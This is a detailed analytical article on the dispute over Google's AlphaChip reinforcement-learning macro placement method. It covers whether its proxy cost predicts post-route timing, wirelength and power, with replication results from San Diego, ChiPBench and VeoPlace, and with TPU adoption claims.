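Mirhoseini and colleagues at Google chose this formula mainly for speed. *On Joint Learning for Solving Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2021), which describes another reinforcement-learning method, gives the same reason for using wirelength and congestion. The Google team also required a fast score to correlate positively with the "true reward" from design software. They included wirelength because it correlates with power and timing, and reported good results on both without optimising either directly. Whether the whole proxy cost predicts the final metrics is disputed.

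Reinforcement learning could include a timing term in the cost. Mirhoseini and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it can use cost functions that are hard to express as smooth equations, such as timing. But timing is hard to estimate quickly enough before the logic cells have their final positions.

### The closed binary

Google released the proxy cost calculation and the method that places the clusters only in a compiled program called plc_client. Researchers can give this program a layout and get the three terms, but they cannot read how it computes them. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues write that the *Nature* article did not clearly document either the calculation or the placement method. They reverse-engineered the rules and published their own version, which TILOS's *Plc client* describes as having almost the same functions as Google's.

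Goldie and colleagues reply that the reverse engineering was unnecessary. They say they supplied binaries to make the program run faster, and that every line of the reinforcement-learning method is open. Other researchers can use the binary to train the agent and compare scores, but they can't check whether a low score comes from a good layout or a flaw in the calculation, or test a better congestion estimate in place of the existing one. The details of the calculation matter because two programs could both calculate "average congestion over the worst 5%" and still give different scores if they drew the routes differently.

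The San Diego work revealed another detail that the *Nature* article does not mention. According to TILOS's *Our Progress*, a log of the project, the released code groups logic cells using positions from an earlier design step. In their first study, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues found that replacing these positions with meaningless ones made the final wires about 7% to 10% longer. Goldie and colleagues object that stacking every component on one point produces badly formed clusters. They saw no loss of quality when they left the positions out altogether on a TPU block. The updated San Diego study, which used newer code and a 7-nanometre design, also found little effect. The detail therefore probably matters less than it first seemed, but outsiders could not test its effect until they knew about it.

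The closed binary also affects how far readers can trust the scores reported by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues in San Diego. The team used its rewritten formula during simulated annealing, partly for speed, but calculated the final scores with Google's binary. Any mismatch between the two versions would most likely have made annealing look worse, because it would have been optimising a slightly different formula from the one used to score it.

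## Did a lower proxy cost mean a better chip layout?

In the San Diego team's tests of AlphaChip, the most detailed public ones, layouts with a lower proxy cost usually had shorter wires after routing, but their signals were not reliably closer to arriving on time. Google's researchers say the team did not run AlphaChip properly. Much of this dispute is about whether AlphaChip reaches a lower proxy cost than other methods, which is a separate question from whether a lower proxy cost means a better layout.

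### Two separate disputes

One dispute is whether reinforcement learning reaches a lower proxy cost than other search methods that try to minimise it, and how much computing it needs. The other is whether a layout with a lower proxy cost than another will also have better post-route metrics.

Whether AlphaChip beats other methods at minimising the proxy cost and whether a lower proxy cost means a better layout are independent questions. AlphaChip could be the best available method for minimising a score that predicts nothing. Comparing the proxy costs that different methods reach can settle only the first question. Settling the second requires putting many layouts through the design software and comparing the results with their proxy costs.

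Goldie and colleagues say that the original 2023 San Diego study gave AlphaChip no pre-training, too little computing power and too little training time. If so, AlphaChip's proxy costs in that study were higher than they should have been. But a good proxy should still predict the timing of a poorly trained agent's layouts, so these three objections bear mainly on the dispute about the method. Goldie and colleagues also object that the study used old manufacturing technologies. This objection bears on the disputes about both the method and the proxy, because the proxy cost formula may suit newer technologies better.

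### Which method reaches the lowest proxy cost?

The San Diego team last revised its updated study in March 2026. The study covers three processor designs, Ariane, BlackParrot and the larger MemPool Group (324 macros), each in 45-, 12- and 7-nanometre technologies, for a total of nine cases. The team ran AlphaChip in three ways. It trained an agent from scratch on each design, and it fine-tuned Google's pre-trained network by training it further on each design. On the Ariane designs only, it also fine-tuned a network it had pre-trained itself, which reached worse proxy costs than Google's. "Fine-tuned AlphaChip" below means the version that started from Google's network.

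Simulated annealing reached the lowest proxy cost in six cases, and AlphaChip in the other three, all versions of MemPool, the largest design. At 12 nanometres, the margin was tiny on Ariane, where annealing scored 0.692 and fine-tuned AlphaChip 0.695, but much wider on BlackParrot, where the scores were 0.683 and 0.825. Annealing also needed far less computing. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, it used about 900 processor-hours, compared with 21,500 for fine-tuned AlphaChip, if one graphics processor (GPU) counts as ten ordinary processors.

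The team also ran the one 7-nanometre test case that Google has released, another version of Ariane. Fine-tuned AlphaChip scored 0.761 and AlphaChip trained from scratch scored 0.772. Both beat the 0.787 listed in Google's code repository, which suggests the team was training the agent correctly. Annealing did better still, scoring 0.750, and it also beat AlphaChip by 1% to 2% on enlarged versions made from two and four copies of the design.

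A group inside Google had already reached a similar conclusion in an unpublished draft called *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*. Markov (2023) describes the group's experiments in *The False Dawn*. The group used 20 of Google's TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. It gave annealing two more kinds of move and a better starting layout, and matched the computing time of the two methods. Annealing then usually found better layouts than reinforcement learning in less time. Pre-training with Google's internal code did not change the comparison.

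Goldie and colleagues reject these results. They say that an independent committee at Google reviewed the draft in 2022 and decided that its experiments did not support its conclusions. They also say they gave the committee short scripts that produced much better reinforcement-learning results and beat the stronger annealing baseline. The TPU blocks are private, so outsiders cannot check either side's results on them. The draft did not compare post-route metrics, so it is relevant only to the dispute about the method.

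Nobody in this argument is neutral. Goldie and Mirhoseini led the development of AlphaChip. According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov co-wrote the Google draft but didn't disclose this in his review of it, and he works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Markov discloses that Andrew Kahng, a senior member of the San Diego team, supervised his doctorate and reviewed the *Nature* article on AlphaChip. Kahng also helped develop RePlAce, one of the programs in the comparison.

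### How the updated study answers the objections

The San Diego team designed its updated study partly to meet Google's objections:

| Objection to the 2023 study | Change in the updated study | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | The team fine-tuned Google's network, which had trained on 20 TPU blocks, and also pre-trained its own | Google's training blocks are private, and the team's own pre-training failed on its more varied sets of MemPool layouts |
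| Too little computing: 26 programs generating practice layouts instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16 | 256 programs and 8 GPUs | Both numbers are still half of those in the *Nature* article |
| Training stopped too early | Twice as many training rounds, and at least three attempts before the team recorded a failure | Some runs still failed, and two identical runs could end differently |
| Only 45- and 12-nanometre designs | New 7-nanometre designs, including Google's Ariane | The 7-nanometre kit is an academic one, and Google's Ariane file lacks the timing data for a full evaluation |

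Pre-training helped on the larger designs. In the five BlackParrot and MemPool cases where both methods succeeded, fine-tuning Google's pre-trained network gave a proxy cost 8% to 15% lower than training from scratch. Goldie and colleagues were therefore right that the 2023 study put AlphaChip at a disadvantage by leaving out pre-training. But annealing still had the lower proxy cost in six of the nine cases, so the missing pre-training does not explain the overall result.

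Goldie and colleagues report that an agent trained from scratch needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. Pre-training mattered less on Ariane in the updated San Diego study, where both agents took about the same time to reach a good layout. The best remaining argument for AlphaChip is that a network trained on TPU blocks may do better on new TPU blocks than on unrelated processors, but only Google can test this.

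The effect of the remaining difference in computing power is uncertain. Goldie and colleagues cite an experiment in which more GPUs gave better layouts, but it used at most eight, the same number the San Diego team used. The San Diego team says that running more than 256 layout-generating programs adds little speed. Neither point establishes what a run at the full scale of the *Nature* article would achieve on these designs.

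Markov also quotes the San Diego team's website, which reports that when the team trained AlphaChip until it stopped improving, some important chip metrics got better and others got worse. More training can lower the proxy cost, but this improves the finished layout only if the proxy cost tracks the layout's quality.

### How well the proxy cost predicts the final metrics

The San Diego team tested the proxy cost itself on 30 layouts of Ariane at 7 nanometres, all produced by AlphaChip trained from scratch, with proxy costs below 1.0. It ran each layout through the design flow and calculated Kendall's tau between the proxy cost and the post-route metrics, including worst negative slack (how late the latest signal is). A positive tau means that layouts with a lower proxy cost tended to have better results.

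| Post-route metric | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order | Tau divided by sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.40 | 70% | 3.1 |
| Power | 0.32 | 66% | 2.5 |
| Total negative slack | 0.09 | 55% | 0.7 |
| Logic-cell area | 0.06 | 53% | 0.4 |
| Worst negative slack | 0.05 | 53% | 0.4 |

The last column compares each tau with what chance alone could produce. If two measures are unrelated, tau for a random sample of *n* items varies around zero with a standard deviation of

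√(2(2*n* + 5) / (9*n*(*n* − 1))),

which is 0.13 for 30 items. Chance would rarely produce the figures for wirelength and power, but it could easily produce those for timing.

The proxy cost and timing could still be related. Within two standard deviations, the true tau for total negative slack could be anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.35. At the top of that range, the proxy cost would rank two in three pairs of layouts correctly. The sample also contains only fairly good layouts, which lowers the correlation through restriction of range, but those are the layouts a search has to choose between.

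Goldie and colleagues had criticised a similar test in the 2023 study. They pointed out that the correlations, though weak, were positive for every metric except area, which AlphaChip does not optimise. They added that proxies in machine learning are often weak, citing the next-word prediction used to train language models. They also objected that the test used a single 45-nanometre design and only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, a limit that excluded most of the study's own results.

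The new test, which uses a 7-nanometre design, partly addresses this. All the AlphaChip results that the team reports for this design fall below the new limit of 1.0. The correlations are again weak and positive. Goldie and colleagues' reading is well supported for wirelength and power, but the timing correlation is so close to zero that its positive sign means little. The test still covers only one design and one search method, so the strength of the correlation for others is unknown.

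### Nine runs with nearly the same score

The San Diego team also trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the same 7-nanometre Ariane, using three random seeds three times each. The proxy cost ranged only from 0.934 to 0.965, while total negative slack ranged from −60 to −355 nanoseconds.

The difference in timing would matter in a real chip. The latest signal missed its deadline by 97 picoseconds in the best run and 198 picoseconds in the worst. If engineers lengthened the 900-picosecond clock period just enough for every signal to arrive on time, the worst layout would run about 9% slower than the best. Power varied by less than 1% across the nine runs, and routed wirelength by about 4%. On this design, the proxy cost is a better guide to power and wirelength than to timing, even though timing varies most.

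Markov explains that timing is so unstable because it often depends on a handful of signal paths, so moving a few macros slightly can change it a lot. Total wirelength and power are more stable because they are sums over the whole design, in which local differences tend to cancel out.

Across the nine runs, however, lower proxy costs did tend to go with better total negative slack. The run with the lowest proxy cost also had the best slack, and the published figures for all nine give a tau of 0.72. Unrelated measures would agree that well only about three times in a thousand. Ten annealing runs on the same design give a tau of 0.29, which could easily be due to chance. The 0.72 is hard to reconcile with the 0.09 from 30 layouts. The larger sample deserves more weight, but the study does not show that the proxy cost is useless for timing. On this design, a lower proxy cost may well make good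 timing more likely without predicting much about how good the timing will be.

### A case where the ranking reversed

BlackParrot at 45 nanometres gives the most striking mismatch between the proxy cost and timing:

| Layout | Proxy cost | Routed wirelength (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total negative slack (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | −3,013 |
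| AlphaChip, fine-tuned | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | −1,487 |
| Commercial program | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | −356 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | −1,203 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | −868 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | −322 |

The layout with the lowest proxy cost, produced by annealing, has the worst total negative slack, so choosing by proxy cost would have selected the layout with the most serious timing problems. The human expert's layout has the best slack despite having the highest proxy cost. Across all six layouts, tau between the two measures is −0.73.

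The formula's wirelength term was 0.054 for both layouts, so the human layout's higher proxy cost came entirely from density (1.158 against annealing's 0.711) and congestion (1.260 against 0.936). But the design software routed both layouts without breaking any manufacturing rules, so the extra crowding did not prevent the wires from fitting. The human layout also ended up with 10% less wire than annealing's, despite the equal wirelength terms.

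Some of the differences in slack may be due to chance, since the table has only one layout from each method. According to Markov, the 2023 study found that total negative slack on this design varied by more than half its average between AlphaChip runs. The twofold gap between annealing and fine-tuned AlphaChip could therefore shrink or reverse in another run. The gap between annealing and the human expert is more than ninefold, which is much harder to explain by chance.

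### All nine cases

BlackParrot at 45 nanometres is an extreme example. Tau is 0.07 for the six layouts of BlackParrot at 12 nanometres and −0.20 for MemPool at 12 nanometres. For all nine cases, the next table compares the two methods that tried to minimise the proxy cost and also shows the human expert's results. Slack at 12 nanometres is given in clock periods because the team could not publish the factory's actual figures.

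| Design | Lower proxy cost: AlphaChip or annealing? | Slack, fine-tuned AlphaChip | Slack, annealing | Slack, human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | Annealing | −52 | −117 | −47 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | Annealing | −1,487 | −3,013 | −322 |
| MemPool, 45 nm | AlphaChip | −32 | −6 | −12 |
| Ariane, 12 nm | Annealing | −201 | −176 | −107 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | Annealing | −43 | −46 | −15 |
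| MemPool, 12 nm | AlphaChip | −2,062 | −1,499 | −1,767 |
| Ariane, 7 nm | Annealing | −105 | −141 | −82 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | Annealing | −1,449 | −425 | −357 |
| MemPool, 7 nm | AlphaChip | −629 | −941 | −193 |

The San Diego team writes that fine-tuned AlphaChip had better total negative slack than annealing in six of the nine cases, although its results table shows five. By either count, annealing's advantage in proxy cost did not lead to better timing. The method with the lower proxy cost had the better slack in only three cases. This gives no sign that a lower proxy cost improves timing. It isn't evidence that a lower proxy cost makes timing worse either, because picking a method at random would do that badly about a quarter of the time.

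The proxy cost agrees much more closely with wirelength. The method with the lower proxy cost also had shorter routed wires in eight of the nine cases. It used less power in seven and tied in one. These results match the pattern in the 30 layouts, although they come from different designs and compare different methods.

Single runs again make the slack comparisons less certain. On Ariane at 7 nanometres, the table shows better slack for AlphaChip (−105 nanoseconds) than for annealing (−141). That annealing layout happened to have the worst slack of the ten that the team produced with different seeds, and five of the other nine beat AlphaChip's −105. The ten annealing runs averaged −94 nanoseconds, while the nine runs of AlphaChip trained from scratch averaged −160. On this design, annealing was better on average at both proxy cost and timing.

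The human layouts are the strongest evidence against using the proxy cost to choose between different kinds of layout. The human expert's layout had a higher proxy cost than fine-tuned AlphaChip's but better total negative slack in all nine cases, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It also had shorter wires in seven of them.

Among AlphaChip's own layouts, however, a lower proxy cost usually came with a better layout. In the five BlackParrot and MemPool cases where fine-tuning reduced the proxy cost by 8% to 15%, it shortened the wires every time and improved total negative slack in four. The proxy cost seems more useful for comparing layouts of a similar style than for comparing AlphaChip's layouts with an engineer's, possibly because its density and congestion terms penalise an arrangement that engineers use deliberately and routing software can handle.

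### Evidence from other placement methods

Other placement methods also rely on early estimates, especially of wirelength. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* introduced ChiPBench, a collection of 20 test circuits, and used it to compare six placement programs with the default one in OpenROAD, an open-source design package. Only eight of the circuits contain macros, so the comparison of macro placement is based on those eight. Each figure below is relative to the default program, which scores 1, and lower is better in every column.

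| Method | Estimated wirelength between macros | Routed wirelength | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.68 | 1.02 | 1.36 |
| AutoDMP | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.31 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.86 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| MaskPlace | 1.68 | 1.15 | 0.98 |

Five methods reduced the estimated wirelength between macros, but only AutoDMP shortened the final wires, and its timing was the worst of all. MaskPlace had by far the worst estimate but the best total negative slack. But Goldie and colleagues cite a finding by AutoDMP's developers that estimates of wirelength, density and congestion, similar to AlphaChip's, correlate with final metrics. The ChiPBench results show that a program can do well on wirelength and congestion and still produce poor timing.

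In this study, the estimated wirelength between macros was only weakly correlated with routed wirelength, timing, power and area. An estimate that included every net, calculated after the logic cells were placed, was very strongly correlated with routed wirelength. But routed wirelength was only weakly correlated with timing, so even a perfect forecast of it would have predicted timing poorly on these circuits.

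The study's separate results for one version of Ariane show how this can happen. Of the seven layouts, AutoDMP's had the least routed wire and MaskPlace's had the most, 38% more than AutoDMP's. Yet AutoDMP's layout had worse timing, with a total negative slack of −1,914 nanoseconds, compared with −245 for MaskPlace's. The design software had added fewer buffers to AutoDMP's layout during timing repair, which saved area and power but left more signals late. Across all seven layouts, tau between estimated macro wirelength and total negative slack is −0.62.

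ChiPBench did not include AlphaChip or test its exact formula. The closest match is the annealing program, which minimised a similar combination of wirelength, density and congestion. Its total negative slack was 31% worse than the default program's. The results support the general warning about early estimates, but they are only weak evidence of how AlphaChip would have done.

VeoPlace, a more recent method, had mostly favourable results (Uchendu, Goel and colleagues, 2026, *See it to Place it*). It shows pictures of earlier layouts and their scores to a model that can interpret images. The model suggests a region for each macro, and an existing placement program then works out the full layout. The search minimises an estimate of wirelength that covers every net and is calculated after the program has placed the logic cells. ChiPBench found that this kind of estimate predicts routed wirelength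 well.

Uchendu and colleagues ran the resulting layouts of four 45-nanometre designs through OpenROAD's full flow. Of the six methods compared, VeoPlace had the shortest routed wires on three designs, and the smallest area and the best or equal-best total negative slack on all four. Minimising wirelength evidently did not harm timing here, although it had with AutoDMP.

The four wins out of four on timing are less informative than they seem. On one design, most methods met every deadline, and on another, all six had the same small total negative slack. On a third, the four-core version of BlackParrot, every method missed its deadlines by a wide margin. The latest signal was about 150 nanoseconds late, and total negative slack differed by less than 0.2% between methods.

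That leaves one design, a version of Ariane, as a useful test of timing. VeoPlace's total negative slack averaged −549 nanoseconds over three runs, compared with −645 for DREAMPlace, the program it guides. The standard deviations were 39 and 61, so the improvement is probably real. VeoPlace's routed wirelength on this design was slightly longer than DREAMPlace's, so the improvement did not come from shorter wires. On the other three designs, its wires were 1% to 3% shorter.

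## Does the use of AlphaChip in Google's own chips settle the question?

Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in at least three generations of its TPUs, so the layouts are good enough for a commercial chip. It is unclear whether they are better than the layouts Google would otherwise have used, because Google has not published a comparison of the same chip built with each. Their use is also weak evidence that the proxy cost predicts a chip's performance, since engineers see more detailed metrics before they accept a layout.

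### Google's case

Goldie and colleagues list the chips that Google has disclosed. Each layout covers one block, and a chip has dozens of blocks.

| Chip | AlphaChip layouts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 10 | August 2020 |
| TPU v5p | 15 | September 2021 |
| Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU | 25 | October 2022 |
| Axion, a general-purpose data-centre processor | 7 | March 2024 |

The TPU dates are when Google finalised the designs for manufacture, and the Axion date is when it adopted the layouts. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) reports that AlphaChip's layouts had shorter wires on average than the TPU design team's in all three TPU generations. According to Goldie and colleagues, AlphaChip's lead grew with each generation. The chip company MediaTek extended AlphaChip for its most advanced chips, and Google DeepMind says this improved their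 power, performance and area. However, MediaTek combined AlphaChip with other industry methods, so its results don't test AlphaChip alone.

The TPU team also had good reasons to refuse inferior layouts. TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project, and Goldie and colleagues say that Google cares far more about the chips' efficiency than about a research paper. They recall that it took a long time to win the team's trust, even after AlphaChip beat human experts on the metrics. If so, a cautious team with access to private data went from using 10 layouts to 25, which it probably would not have done if the tool had kept causing problems.

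Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind study from May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible ranked anonymous layouts by their final metrics, and a panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by human experts and then commercial programs. It beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. If AlphaChip and the first program were equally good, AlphaChip would win at least 13 of the 17 untied blocks only about 2% of the time.

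This is the best evidence Google has described, but it has not published the metrics behind the rankings. Goldie and colleagues say that the vendors' licences prohibit public comparisons. However, Cheng and colleagues in San Diego published results for a Cadence program, and Cadence allowed them to release their scripts. Markov reports that a former Google researcher's lawsuit alleges the opposite result, with Google getting better layouts from commercial tools before it submitted the *Nature* article. Goldie and colleagues respond to the researcher's wider allegation of fraud by citing a court declaration in which a Google investigator says the researcher admitted having no evidence for it. Without the metrics, outsiders can't check either account of how AlphaChip compared with the commercial tools.

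### The results in the *Nature* article

Google's most detailed published figures for TPU blocks are in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021). The researchers pre-trained AlphaChip on 20 TPU blocks, then fine-tuned it for up to six hours on each of five others. They compared the results with layouts from RePlAce and with the human layouts that Google had used in the previous TPU.

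Each cell below gives the figures for RePlAce, the human layout and AlphaChip, in that order. Slack is shown as a positive amount of lateness, so lower is better in every column.

| Block | Worst slack (picoseconds) | Total slack (nanoseconds) | Area (mm²) | Power (watts) | Wirelength (metres) | Horizontal congestion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 374 / 136 / 84 | 233.7 / 47.6 / 23.3 | 1.693 / 1.681 / 1.682 | 3.70 / 3.74 / 3.59 | 52.1 / 51.1 / 51.3 | 1.82 / 0.13 / 0.34 |
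| 2 | 97 / 75 / 59 | 6.6 / 98.1 / 170.0 | 0.786 / 0.830 / 0.695 | 3.52 / 3.56 / 3.13 | 61.1 / 62.9 / 59.1 | 1.58 / 0.23 / 0.45 |
| 3 | 193 / 18 / 11 | 3.9 / 0.2 / 2.2 | 0.867 / 0.870 / 0.868 | 1.36 / 1.42 / 1.38 | 18.8 / 20.7 / 20.8 | 0.19 / 0.22 / 0.04 |
| 4 | 58 / 58 / 52 | 11.2 / 17.9 / 0.7 | 0.944 / 0.948 / 0.943 | 2.21 / 2.17 / 2.21 | 27.4 / 29.2 / 28.5 | 0.03 / 0.00 / 0.03 |
| 5 | 156 / 107 / 68 | 254.6 / 97.2 / 141.0 | 1.477 / 1.481 / 1.472 | 3.24 / 3.23 / 3.28 | 31.8 / 38.0 / 36.6 | 0.04 / 0.00 / 0.01 |

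AlphaChip had better worst slack than the human layout on all five blocks. It had smaller area on four, lower power and shorter wires on three, and better total negative slack on two. Mirhoseini and colleagues describe its layouts as "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics. That description is fair for wirelength, where AlphaChip was never more than 0.3% worse, but generous for total negative slack, which was 73% worse on block 2 and 45% worse on block 5.

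They treat timing as a requirement to meet, however, rather than something to minimise. They say that, at this stage, a layout is unlikely to meet its timing requirements later if its worst slack is well above 150 picoseconds, and is unusable if its congestion is over 1%. All the human and AlphaChip layouts pass this test, while RePlAce's layouts of blocks 1, 2 and 3 fail.

Much of AlphaChip's power advantage comes from block 2. Across all five blocks combined, AlphaChip's layouts use 3.8% less power than the human ones, but without block 2 the saving is 0.9%. AlphaChip's area is also 16% smaller on block 2, compared with less than 1% on any other block, and its total negative slack is worst there. This may be because the design software did less timing repair on this layout, as it did on AutoDMP's layout of Ariane.

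The table doesn't show how much results vary between runs. Mirhoseini and colleagues repeated AlphaChip's fine-tuning eight times on Ariane, and the proxy cost had a standard deviation of only 0.0022. But they reported only the proxy cost and its three terms for these runs, and in the San Diego reruns, layouts with nearly equal proxy costs differed widely in timing. In Markov's summary of the 2023 San Diego results, worst slack on a 45-nanometre Ariane had a standard deviation of 28% of its average. AlphaChip's lead over the human layouts in worst slack was 10% on block 4, 21% on block 2 and 36% to 39% on the others. Any one of these leads could be luck, but if the two methods were equally good, AlphaChip would lead on all five blocks only about 3% of the time.

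All of these figures predate detailed routing. The software had planned the wire routes only coarsely and had not yet built the clock network. Later steps could reduce or reverse a difference of 20 or 50 picoseconds in worst slack.

The table also doesn't describe the chips that AlphaChip helped to design. Markov (2024) points out in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that the table's blocks come from an earlier TPU generation, which Google had already manufactured. Mirhoseini and colleagues needed such blocks so that they could compare their results with finished human layouts. As a result, Google has published detailed metrics for one set of chips and production claims for another.

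### Disputes over the baselines

Markov objects that the *Nature* article doesn't state the human designers' qualifications or how much effort they put in. He adds that Google later said these designers had used commercial placement tools, so the baseline is not purely human work. Mirhoseini and colleagues describe the baseline as the production design, which the TPU team improved over several months with feedback from commercial software.

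A layout that Google built is a more realistic baseline than one made for a research paper. It isn't necessarily the best its designers could have done, because engineers can stop when a layout meets its targets. The measurements also may not match exactly, because the TPU team supplied the human layouts' metrics and, as Mirhoseini and colleagues acknowledge, may have used a slightly different version of the design software.

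The RePlAce baseline has a different problem. Markov says that RePlAce works best with millions of separate cells, and that grouping them into clusters took away its advantage. Mirhoseini and colleagues write that clustering improved RePlAce's results in their tests. They also used a stricter density limit than the default because it worked better. Goldie and colleagues add that they consulted Andrew Kahng, one of RePlAce's developers, about the settings before publication. Mirhoseini and colleagues seem to have made a serious attempt to run RePlAce well, but they did not use its option for improving timing, which was the version most relevant to the timing columns.

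Independent researchers could resolve these disputes if they had the five blocks, but Google keeps them private. "People cannot say the claims are wrong," the computer scientist Moshe Vardi told *Communications of the ACM*, but he added that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. The magazine asked Google and DeepMind for such results and did not get them, according to its article *Updates Spark Uproar*.

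In the same report, Patrick Madden of Binghamton University averaged wirelength over 18 public designs, using the San Diego team's results from Google's released code. Google's method needed 35% more wire than RePlAce, and simulated annealing needed 17% more. Goldie and colleagues' complaints about how the San Diego team first trained AlphaChip probably apply to these results too, and shorter wires don't guarantee better timing.

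Goldie and colleagues say they did use public designs, including Ariane in the *Nature* article and a set from a 2015 research contest in a later paper. But the *Nature* article scores its Ariane layouts by proxy cost, and Markov says the 2015 designs have only a few macros each. Goldie and colleagues also argue that no open designs exist for the most advanced manufacturing technologies. They say they asked the San Diego team more than ten times for the netlists behind its 45-nanometre results and did not receive them.

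Markov also cites a 2023 open contest in macro placement, which tested programs on 198 designs that the contestants had not seen. The top six teams all used conventional optimisation without machine learning. Google did not enter, so the results are not direct evidence of how AlphaChip would have done.

### Could a weaker layout have ended up in a TPU?

Markov offers several explanations for how Google could use AlphaChip in its chips even if other methods are better. One is "dogfooding", the common practice of companies using their own products even when they are inferior. Another is that some blocks do not affect the speed of the whole chip, so a slightly worse layout there would do little harm. Goldie and colleagues call it "absurd on its face" to suggest that Google accepted inferior layouts to support a paper.

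Their argument about incentives is convincing for layouts that would noticeably slow a TPU or raise its power use. It is less convincing for a block with timing slack, where the team could accept a small loss to finish the layout in hours instead of weeks. Google could narrow the disagreement by saying which of the 50 TPU layouts were for blocks that limit the clock speed.

Later work may also have improved the layouts. Mirhoseini and colleagues say that in production they adjusted AlphaChip's layouts with simulated annealing, mainly to correct the orientation of the macros. A third party then built the clock network and did the detailed routing and final optimisation. Markov complains that the article doesn't evaluate annealing's effect on chip metrics, but its methods section gives averages. On average, annealing shortened the wires by 1.07%, changed total negative slack by about 1.2 nanoseconds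 and hardly affected congestion. Google later replaced it with a simpler step that takes a few minutes. This annealing therefore doesn't explain why the layouts were usable.

The third party's work could have mattered more, but outsourcing these steps is standard practice, and a layout made by a human would have gone through them too. The steps make it harder to credit AlphaChip with the quality of the finished chip, but they are not evidence that its layout received special help.

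Commercial software may also have helped before AlphaChip started, by supplying the earlier positions that the released code used to group logic cells. In Goldie and colleagues' test on a block of a sixth-generation TPU, leaving out those positions made the wires 0.8% shorter and total negative slack 5% worse. A reader commenting on Communications of the ACM's report objected that this block has 4 to 12 times less wire than the blocks in the *Nature* article and is only about 24% full, so almost any layout might work well. The objection is reasonable, although the updated San Diego study also found that leaving out the positions had little effect.

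### What adoption can show

A chip that ships and works proves that its layouts were acceptable, meaning that the components fit, the wires connected them, and the signals arrived on time at the product's clock speed. Repeated use shows that the people who saw the private data found AlphaChip worth keeping. They may have kept it because its layouts were good, because it saved engineering time, or both.

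Adoption doesn't show how the same chip would have performed with other layouts. A TPU generation also differs from the previous one in its architecture and manufacturing technology, so a faster chip is not evidence of a better macro placement. Google DeepMind writes that AlphaChip has led to "higher-performance chips", but its chart compares wirelength, not speed or power. The proxy cost predicted wirelength better than any other final metric in the San Diego tests.

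Even the number of adopted layouts is hard to interpret without knowing how many blocks Google tried AlphaChip on. Suppose that AlphaChip and the engineers are equally good on average, and that the difference in wirelength between their layouts of the same block is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3%. If the team always uses the layout with less wire, it will choose AlphaChip for about half the blocks, and on those blocks AlphaChip's wires will be 2.4% shorter on average. The saving is real and a good reason to have a second method, but it would not mean that AlphaChip was the better one. If Google's published averages cover only the blocks where the team chose AlphaChip, this selection could explain some of the reported advantage, though it would less easily explain a lead that grows with every generation.

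Selection among layouts also limits what adoption can show about the proxy cost. Suppose AlphaChip produces 20 layouts with nearly equal proxy costs, and an engineer runs them all through the design software and keeps the one with the best timing. The final layout may be excellent even if the proxy cost can't predict timing at all, because the engineer chose it using the software's timing results. Markov suggests that Google could have obtained good results by making many attempts with different settings, and notes that annealing could be used in the same way. The successful chips are evidence that the whole process works, including the checks by software and engineers.

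### The comparison that would show more

In a fair test, Google would choose the blocks before anyone had seen a layout. AlphaChip, a human expert, a commercial program and simulated annealing would each lay out every block from the same netlist and outline, within a stated limit on time and computing. Every layout would then go through the rest of the design flow in the same version of the software, with the same settings. Each automatic method would need several runs because timing varies so much, and the results would have to include failures.

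The 2020 blind study already had some of these features, including anonymous layouts and final metrics. Google could publish its data without revealing the designs, for instance as percentage differences from the human layout, and outsiders would learn much more from that than from another count of adopted layouts. To test the proxy cost as well, Google would have to publish each layout's proxy cost beside its final metrics.

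This would still compare software estimates. Measuring deployed performance would require manufacturing two versions of a chip that differ only in their macro placement, then measuring the highest clock speed and power draw of several chips of each version. The cost of manufacturing a second version of a TPU would be hard to justify, but a small test chip could hold two copies of a public processor such as Ariane, one with each layout. Measuring each copy separately would matter because the slowest block in a full chip can hide an improvement in another.

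### The record since 2021

In a commentary that *Nature* published alongside the 2021 article, an expert urged other researchers to replicate the results. The expert retracted the commentary after outside attempts at replication ran into obstacles. In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the article warning that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating.

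Goldie and colleagues say the investigation, which included a second round of peer review, ended in April 2024 entirely in their favour. They quote a message from a *Nature* editor, Karl Ziemelis, who recommended an addendum instead of a correction because "there is little that actually needs correcting". The addendum appeared in September 2024, and *Nature* removed its warning. Google released a pre-trained version of AlphaChip at the same time.

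The editors' decision is evidence against the charge that the article was seriously wrong. It provided no new comparison with other methods, and the private blocks were not released. Markov, whose critique appeared in *Communications of the ACM* that November, argues that the addendum addressed none of the major concerns and that one more private TPU block could not support firm conclusions. He also warns that outsiders cannot rule out that a test design was among the training examples, because Google did not release the pre-training data. Goldie and colleagues published a reply the same month denying any such contamination.

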